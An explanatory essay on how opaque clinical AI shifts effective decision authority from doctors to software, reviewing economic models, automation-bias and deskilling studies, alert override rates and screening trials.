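# Who decides when clinicians rely on opaque AI, and how medicine can govern it

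## What does it mean to hold authority over a clinical decision?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to inform a patient's care. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), mark suspected fractures on X-rays and draft notes. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning their users cannot inspect how an input leads to an output. The law and the medical profession still treat the clinician as the one who decides.

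In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital doctor on a night shift opens a patient's record and sees a sepsis risk score of 40%, with nothing to show where the figure came from. The patient looks tired but not obviously ill, and other patients are waiting. The doctor starts antibiotics. The order carries the doctor's name, but that doesn't settle who made the decision.

The doctor could have ignored the score, but without it there would have been no antibiotics, and other people chose what it predicts and from which data. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which in medicine usually belongs to a licensed clinician. Effective authority, which they call "real" authority, is control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. Their examples come from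 companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but has little reason to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. In such cases the boss practises deference, acting on another's judgment without checking the grounds for it.

### The model, with numbers

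Aghion and Tirole model this simply. A principal holds the formal right to choose among several projects, and an agent advises her. At the start, the projects look identical to both, and at least one would do real damage. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, though effort is burdensome. If the principal knows the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent knows them, she accepts the agent's proposal because it is better on average than doing nothing. If neither knows, she chooses no project. The agent therefore decides, in effect, in (1 − E)e of cases.

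In the clinical case, the doctor is the principal and the software is the agent. If the doctor can establish the facts independently in 30% of cases (E = 0.3) and the software always has an informed answer (e = 1), the software has effective authority in (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.7, or 70%, of cases. The doctor has formal authority in every case but effective authority only in the other 30%.

A doctor can lose most of the control over a decision and the patient can still do much better, if the adviser's aims match the doctor's closely enough. Let B be the best available outcome, and α the share of B that the principal gets on average when the agent's favourite project goes ahead. Ignoring the cost of gathering information, the principal can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. With α = 0.9, that is 0.3B + 0.63B, or 0.93B. A doctor working alone would get 0.3B, since in the model a principal without facts or advice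 does nothing and gains nothing. With a poorly matched adviser, α = 0.5, the total is 0.65B, still more than double what the doctor would get alone.

The same equations also give the value of the right to overrule. If the doctor gave up that right, the system's answer would take effect whenever there was one. The outcome would change only when both had the facts but their objectives favored different options. With everyone's effort held fixed, the expected loss is Ee(1 − α)B, so the right is worth most to a well-informed doctor whose objectives the system matches poorly. With the numbers above, the loss is 0.03B when α is 0.9 and 0.15B when α is 0.5.

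It also follows that a good adviser makes checking less worthwhile. The principal's gain from a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − αe)B, which is the whole of B if the adviser is useless and a tenth of B if e = 1 and α = 0.9. Aghion and Tirole add two conditions that push the same way: a superior with many subordinates looks less closely at each, and a superior with little time is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look. A night shift supplies both. None of this requires the doctor to be careless. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice with too little scrutiny, would come on top of it.)

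### Where software fits the model badly

The agent in the model is a person who sometimes proposes the project that suits his own career. Software has no such interests, and other people set its aims. The developer, the company or group that builds the system, decides which outcome it should predict and from whose records. The deployer, the hospital, practice or insurer that puts it into use, may choose the alert threshold, which is the predicted risk above which the system warns. So α describes how well those people's choices suit the patient, and the 70% in the example reflects their choices more than the program itself. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, goes further and argues that the training data, the measure of error used in training and the screen design already amount to a form of medical regulation. The paper offers no data for this, and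 "regulation" seems too strong for something a doctor can lawfully ignore, but it is right that these design choices influence clinical decisions.

In the model, an agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because a blind guess could hurt him too. A typical clinical risk model, by contrast, returns a number for any patient whose record contains the inputs, however little that patient resembles the people in the training data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, notes that some designs pass selected cases to a human expert. Where a system lacks that feature, a clinician can't tell from the screen whether an estimate of 40% is well founded or baseless.

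Other assumptions are merely too simple. Aghion and Tirole let each party learn everything or nothing, whereas a doctor nearly always knows something (a temperature, a blood pressure, how the patient looked yesterday), and no system is right every time. Their principal also knows how closely the adviser's aims match her own, which a doctor using a bought-in product usually does not. The 70% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real ward. One way Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring effective authority in practice is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The medical equivalent is to count overrides, a clinician's decisions to act against a system's output. This measure is imperfect because it can't distinguish a doctor who checked and agreed from one who never checked.

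### From alerts to autonomous systems

AI systems differ in how much they decide before a clinician acts. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices built on generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's autonomy scale, which runs from non-directive information, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. A separate scale covers the harm from relying on a wrong output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives a health risk score and prescribing medication as examples of the two ends of the autonomy scale. The discussion paper changes no rules, but its autonomy scale also works for older kinds of software.

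An alert warns the clinician that a patient may be in trouble, but leaves open what is wrong and what to do. A risk score generally settles more, because it adds a number that can be used to rank which patients need attention first. However, an alert already includes a threshold for how much risk is enough to act on, while a bare score leaves that judgment to the doctor.

An image reader goes further and reports a finding, such as a fracture or a bleed. Strong and colleagues cite work in which such help improved trainee radiologists' detection of hip fractures, and other work in which it served as a second reader for emergency chest X-rays. The radiologist can look at the same image, so E need not fall very far. A doctor given a forecast that a patient will develop sepsis by morning can examine the patient and order tests, but can't see whether the forecast is right until morning. If the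 patient is treated before then, even the outcome may not show what would have happened without treatment.

A language-model assistant writes text, such as an answer to a clinical question or a summary of a long record. Clinicians can easily miss what the assistant has determined, because they can read every word of the result but can't see what a summary omits. To find an omission, they have to go back to the full record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

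An insurer's coverage tool informs the decision whether to pay for care, and the treating doctor has no formal authority over that decision. The doctor can order a scan, but the patient may go without it if the insurer refuses to pay. The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, adopted policy on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. According to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, the AMA opposes replacing physician review in these decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, and it wants AI in patient care to operate under physician oversight.

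Autonomous clinical AI carries out a clinical act, such as renewing a prescription, without a clinician reviewing each case. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) names LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, as the first autonomous diagnostic system. This arrangement most closely resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, where the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards, at some loss. When a system only advises, the clinician keeps the formal right to decide but may lose effective control. With autonomous AI, the formal right over the individual case has moved from the clinician to the system, and humans keep only the power to stop or correct it later.

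### Complexity and secrecy

A system can be opaque because it is complex. A neural network combines so many learned weights that even its designers may be unable to say why it gave a patient a particular score, and publishing the weights would not help a doctor understand it.

An AI system can also be opaque because someone keeps it secret. A score that adds up a dozen ordinary measurements would be easy to follow if the developer published the formula, but the developer may prefer to treat it as a trade secret. The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises, but these omit most of the information in the applications, as Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Secrecy can also keep information from the developer. A device maker may license a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, from another company and build on it. Mintz's *FDA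 In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists "limited visibility" into these models among the FDA's concerns.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A contract or a law can end secrecy quickly, while complexity calls for new technical methods or for trust based on something other than understanding. Many commercial products have both problems, so disclosure alone would only partly help the clinician.

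Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify without effort, from soft information, which the listener can only take as a suggestion. Hard information gives even an uninformed principal some leverage, because she can withhold approval until the agent proves that the proposal is not harmful. An opaque AI score is soft information because the system cannot give the doctor a reason that the doctor could verify.

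### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A person is responsible for a decision when it was theirs to get right, so that praise or blame for it is fair. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and is one form of accountability.

These can fall on different people. In the antibiotics case, the doctor has to explain the order to the patient and may have to defend it in court, while whoever chose what the score predicts will probably never hear of the patient. Aghion and Tirole reported in 1997 that a growing number of legal specialists wanted liability to depend on the features of an organisation that affect real authority. On that view, a parent company with few subsidiaries should bear more liability than a parent with many, because it was better placed to monitor them. By the same argument,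 a doctor who has time to check a score would bear more liability than one who doesn't. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 31% of doctors ranked clear liability frameworks first among seven regulatory steps that might increase their trust in AI.

### How widely clinicians use these systems

In that survey, 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question in January and February 2026 named at least one use of AI in their practice, and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA combined the two groups to announce the much-repeated figure that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. The fair comparison with 2023 is 72% against 38%, which is still a steep rise. The list of uses that physicians could tick also grew from 15 to 17 in 2026, and all the answers are self-reports. The 9% matter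 too, because a doctor who does not know which tools are running is badly placed to check them.

Physicians mostly used AI for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, at 30%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. But a summary of the standard of care can influence treatment just as a risk score can, and the AMA did not ask how often physicians checked the underlying studies.

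Surveys of doctors may also miss prediction software that runs inside the electronic health record. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports US government figures showing that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system in 2024, most commonly to predict risks for inpatients. The share was 86% among hospitals in a larger system and 37% among independent hospitals. Four in five hospitals used models from the company that sold them the records software.

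The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* is a public list of AI products that firms may market in the United States. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a matching total. The FDA authorised 42 of them in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone. About three-quarters belong to radiology, so most of the list is image readers and related imaging software. The language-model assistants that doctors now use are mostly absent. Around the time of the discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The list is also incomplete for older kinds of AI, because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

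A place on the list means that a firm may sell a device, but it is little evidence that patients do better when clinicians rely on it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every device authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357, Lunde linked 34 to a registered prospective trial and found three whose evaluation covered outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search would have missed studies that did not name the product, but even a tenfold undercount would leave nearly all of these devices without evidence on patient outcomes. In the model's terms, doctors are deferring to advisers whose e and α hardly anyone has measured.

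## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from AI?

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues planted mistakes in ChatGPT's advice and gave it to doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wanted it, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then marked the reasoning.

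Doctors who saw only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If those doctors matched the first group on the cases without errors, they must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. A wrong recommendation would then have prevented a correct diagnosis nearly three times in ten. Even that figure includes doctors who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a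 digest of research for doctors.

### Automation bias or plain misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias. Their registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger difference in scores as a sign of stronger bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of misinformation in general. On that view, doctors who got the same wrong answer from a textbook or a colleague would also have done worse.

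The objection is a good one, because both groups got their advice from the same software. To answer it, a trial would have to present identical recommendations, word for word, as the work of an experienced colleague. That makes four groups, with right or wrong advice attributed either to software or to a person. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two differences:

(score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

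The result should be about zero if misinformation alone explains the effect, and positive if doctors are especially prone to following automated advice. Measuring this quantity as precisely as Qazi and colleagues measured their single difference would take about four times as many participants, or 176 doctors instead of 44.

A fifth group, with no advice at all, would show whether doctors do worse with a ChatGPT that is often wrong than without it, which matters more to patients. The comparison group in Pakistan had good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from the errors with the benefit of the good advice the other doctors didn't get. If unaided doctors would have scored 73% on these cases, a ChatGPT that was wrong half the time left its users no worse off than having none, but if they would have scored 80%, it did real damage. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities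 because it had no unaided group.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* is the closest existing comparison of advice from software and from colleagues. In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. For some patients they saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, and for others they saw an AI suggestion, with or without a simple explanation. The AI suggestions shifted prescriptions significantly, and the other doctors' doses did not. This is only weak evidence that software influences doctors more than colleagues do, because the difference between a statistically significant effect and a non-significant one may still be due to chance. A record of what colleagues prescribed is also weaker advice than a recommendation. The experiment measured how far doctors changed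 their doses, but not whether they changed them in the wrong direction.

So far, the critics have the stronger argument about the cause. A score gap is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, which means too little scrutiny, because a doctor can check an answer with reasonable care and still be fooled. But these objections don't change the practical finding that doctors trained in the weaknesses of language models, who were free to ignore the advice, made more wrong diagnoses when the advice was wrong.

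### A traffic light for bad answers

The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a prompt meant to steer behaviour without removing any choice. The nudge combined a general notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the ratings from three language models of different families.

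Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be trivial or large.

It is harder to say whether the intervention reduced automation bias. A pure nudge would only remind doctors to check, but this traffic light also indicated which answers were likely to be wrong. Doctors could have improved just by deferring to the three checking models instead of ChatGPT. To find out, the researchers could have given a third group a light that urged caution on every case. It would also be useful to know what happens when the three models share ChatGPT's mistake and the light turns green for a wrong answer, since false reassurance might leave the doctor worse off than no signal. The trial also tested the notice and the light only together, so the benefit of either alone is unknown.

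### Learning from patients who contradict the system

In both of those trials, the doctors had to use their own medical knowledge to recognise an error. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked whether physicians would drop a false belief about a system if they could see the results as they came in. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and, after exclusions, analysed 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

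Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever class they were in, so the classification was worthless. Physicians nonetheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100 at 69.5 for the first class and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5.

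The harm is undertreatment. Out of 30 patients in the less favoured class, the average physician left about ten more untreated than in the favoured class. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five of those ten stayed ill but would have recovered with treatment.

The physicians' evidence against the system was less clear than it looks. A typical participant saw about 27 treated patients in one class and 17 in the other. With so few patients, a gap of 15 points between the two recovery rates would arise by chance nearly three times in ten, even if the classification were useless. So a participant who began by trusting the system had little reason to abandon that trust completely.

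The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but physicians gave 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. This was partly because they treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left only six or seven untreated for comparison, so they mostly saw people take the drug and recover. The rating of 47.2 has little to do with trust in AI, since the system had advised that those patients would barely respond. The classification explains the 20-point difference between the groups, and a general tendency to credit treatments with recoveries explains much of the remaining overestimate.

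Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among ordinary internet users, in a version that did not attribute the classification to AI. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point, because a false label seems to mislead people whoever supplies it. The researchers also concede that deferring may have been sensible, since the participants knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the system was validated or experimental. In ordinary practice, a doctor who dropped an established classification after a few dozen patients would usually be making a mistake.

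### Wrong advice outside the laboratory

There is less evidence from actual care, and it is older. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A quarter is close to the rough estimate from the Pakistani trial, though this may be a coincidence. Many clinicians can read an electrocardiogram themselves, so they could have caught the error.

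By contrast, a chatbot trial in working clinics found little sign that doctors deferred to the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the paper goes too far in calling it compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions, because a doctor can follow advice and still write the note in the usual style.

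### Ignoring the software

Clinicians reject most of the automated advice they see, if prescribing alerts are counted. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports a rate of 90% from 16 studies. For medication alerts of all kinds, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% across 23 studies.

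Doctors are right to override many of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed the records for 382 alerts from one system and judged 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right more than 90% of the time. The study deliberately chose medications whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts is lower than it would be for alerts in general.

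*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so clinicians also miss warnings that could prevent harm. How often clinicians override an alert they should have followed depends greatly on the kind of alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 63.4% to 100% of drug-allergy alert overrides appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similar spread, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. This range is wide partly because the studies covered different alerts and used different definitions of "appropriate". Only five of their 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

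High override rates are therefore poor evidence that clinicians keep control by exercising judgment, because doctors can dismiss alerts without checking them, just as they can accept them without checking.

Doctors also ignore advice much better than a pop-up warning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American-style generalists, 26 senior and 24 in training, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour.

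Physicians from family, internal and emergency medicine scored a median of 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this literature. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that scored far higher than they did. Some may have rejected right answers, while others may never have obtained them because they asked the wrong questions.

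### Why a team can do worse than its better member

The same doctor can both over-rely and under-rely on AI in a single day. For example, a system might be right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone in 80. If the doctor uses the system and catches six of its ten errors but overturns nine of its 90 correct answers, the pair is right in 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 cases, seven more than the doctor alone and three fewer than the system alone. The four errors the doctor accepted are over-reliance, and the nine correct answers the doctor overturned are under-reliance. The pair beats the system only if the doctor corrects its errors more often than they overturn its correct answers.

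Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that, in their review, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the human and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also reports that the review found teams beat both less often than expected.

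A larger analysis from outside medicine, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), suggests why. It collected 106 experiments from many fields, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their effect sizes. Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The combination gained 0.46 over the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was stronger. People who know a task well can apparently tell which advice to take, while people whom the AI outperforms tend to overrule it when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has probably become the stronger partner in more clinical tasks as systems have improved since then.

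Researchers at the Max Planck Society found that humans and AI make systematically different diagnostic errors, and that a human often knew the answer when the AI failed. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining the diagnoses of several humans and several AI models gave the most reliable results. This method pools separate answers. Showing a doctor a recommendation and leaving the doctor to decide seems to waste much of the knowledge that pooling can use.

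### What pushes clinicians one way or the other

The clearest condition for over-reliance is that the clinician cannot judge the AI's answer. The physicians in the Vinas experiments knew nothing about the disease. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) cites trials in which non-specialists were the most likely to accept wrong classifications. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experienced readers' accuracy also fell, but by less.

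Clinicians also follow wrong advice when they are short of time, and expertise does not fully protect them. Ibrahim and Hudson describe a study in which expert pathologists under time pressure abandoned their own correct assessments for the AI's wrong ones. This is more worrying than a doctor failing to spot an error, because the pathologists had already reached the right answer.

Under-reliance appears when a system has often raised false alarms, as prescribing alerts have, when clinicians can dismiss its advice with one click, and when they have already formed their own view. In the interviews behind *Nothing works without the doctor*, many physicians preferred to complete their own assessment before looking at the system's, and often relied on their own when they could not follow the system's reasoning. This habit protects patients from bad advice, but it also leads physicians to discard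 good advice from any system that is more accurate than they are but can't explain its reasoning.

Doctors' attitudes to AI seem to matter less than one might expect. In the first Vinas experiment, physicians who thought well of AI were no more likely to follow the false classification. In the intensive-care study, neither attitudes to AI nor clinical experience predicted how doctors used its suggestions. The finding on experience is somewhat at odds with the mammography experiment. Experience may help more when a doctor can see the error directly, as in reading an image, than when the right dose is uncertain for everyone.

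### Losing the ability to check

Automation bias affects individual decisions, and a doctor can in principle correct it on the next one, but loss of skill builds up slowly. A clinician who relies on a system for months may get less practice at the task and become worse at it, which gives them more reason to rely on the system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would gradually lower E, the chance that the doctor can establish the facts independently. If the software always has an answer, a fall in E from 0.30 to 0.24 means that, without anyone choosing it, the share of cases the software effectively decides rises from 70% to 76%.

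The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI to detect adenomas at the end of 2021 and afterwards chose at random which examinations would use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after that date. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The six-point fall had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

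The study was retrospective and had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same period. Any other change around the end of 2021, in workload or in the kind of patients referred, could have contributed to the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The Hospitalist reports that detection fell further in centres that had started with higher rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. The pattern is weak evidence for that reading, because centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next for purely statistical reasons.

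A Norwegian trial that followed individual doctors found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was no different from the starting rate after adjustment.

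In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. AI had made no detectable difference to these experienced doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

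Training with AI may even improve skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI later did better examinations without it than doctors who trained conventionally, though the study compared only six people. Loss of skill is still a plausible danger, supported by one sizeable study but not by a more careful one. Neither of those two studies measured whether doctors who had lost skill accepted more wrong advice, so they don't show whether losing skill leads to deference.

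### From vignettes to wards

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static written cases or structured tasks. Written cases could understate the danger of wrong AI advice because they supply the relevant facts, whereas a doctor on a ward has to find them and may stop looking once a system has offered an answer. They could also exaggerate the danger, because a real doctor can go back to the bedside, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and a nurse or pharmacist may catch the mistake before it reaches the patient.

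These experiments are especially poor evidence of how often harm occurs, because the experimenter sets the error rate. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations to one group were wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers scores by about 28 points, twice the average loss, then a system that errs in one case out of 20 would lower them by 1.4 points on average, and its good advice in the other 19 could easily outweigh that. But rare errors may be harder to catch, since a long run of good answers gives a doctor less reason to check the next one. The trial's six cases in 75 minutes were too few for that trust to form.

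Readers in the mammography experiment did much worse when the AI was wrong. But in a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. The AI presumably misled some radiologists in the trial at times, but it was right often enough, and its errors overlapped little enough with theirs, that more cancers were found overall. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

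Few studies measure patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues found that researchers usually judged human-AI teams by short-term performance on a task and rarely tested accountability or patient safety empirically. Better diagnosis does not necessarily improve patients' health. In a 2026 Kenyan trial described by Hindustan Times, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

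## Is it reasonable to rely on a system nobody can inspect?

Doctors who rely on software will sometimes be wrong, but so will doctors who rely on textbooks, colleagues or their own memory. Errors alone therefore don't make relying on software unreasonable. A more specific objection is that doctors should not act on a conclusion whose grounds are hidden, but medicine could not function if they applied that rule consistently.

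### The case for reliance

In the philosophy paper *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can reasonably believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A patient can rationally accept a cardiologist's diagnosis even if the patient can't carry out, judge or even understand the relevant studies. Hardwig also argues that a layperson who insisted on independent judgment about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Asking other doctors about the cardiologist doesn't make the patient independent, because the patient then depends on those doctors too.

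Software does not quite fit Hardwig's account, in which the chain of experts has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A radiologist who reports a tumour has looked at it, but the developer of an image reader has never seen the patient's scan and has evidence only that the software is usually right about similar scans. So the argument also needs the premise that a good enough track record can substitute for reasons.

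Medicine has long accepted treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. If careful testing matters more than explanation for drugs and surgery, it is hard to see why software should be different. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because doctors can follow its reasoning will miss diagnoses that the other system would have caught. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretable systems, acknowledges that critics call this preference a "lethal prejudice".

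### What the Swedish trial supports

The mammography trial is the best evidence that such reliance can benefit patients. The software sorted examinations by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women either way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

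The detection percentages are shares of all the cancers found either at screening or in the interval afterwards. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 surfaced later, so screening caught 80.5% of the total (6.4 / 7.95). Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. AI-supported screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer surfaced afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would apparently have stayed hidden for at least two years without AI. Some were presumably dangerous tumours caught early, while others might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each.

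The trial ruled out a large rise in missed cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper end of the confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. Two other prospective studies in the 2026 review found smaller gains in detection, of 4% when AI replaced one of two radiologists and 14% in Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan.

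Women in the Swedish trial benefited without the radiologists having to understand the network. But the trial tested the software together with radiologists who read every scan, so a hospital that bought different software or removed the radiologists could not rely on the same result.

### A colleague, a model and a blood test

In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) accept that colleagues are opaque too, since an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance often can't say how. They argue that a model is still a different kind of adviser because nobody can question it or hold it to account, its errors affect whole groups of patients, and the evidence for it concerns a population, while the doctor has to decide about one person.

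Laboratory tests are a good check on this argument. Doctors act on blood results all day, and they can't question the analyser.

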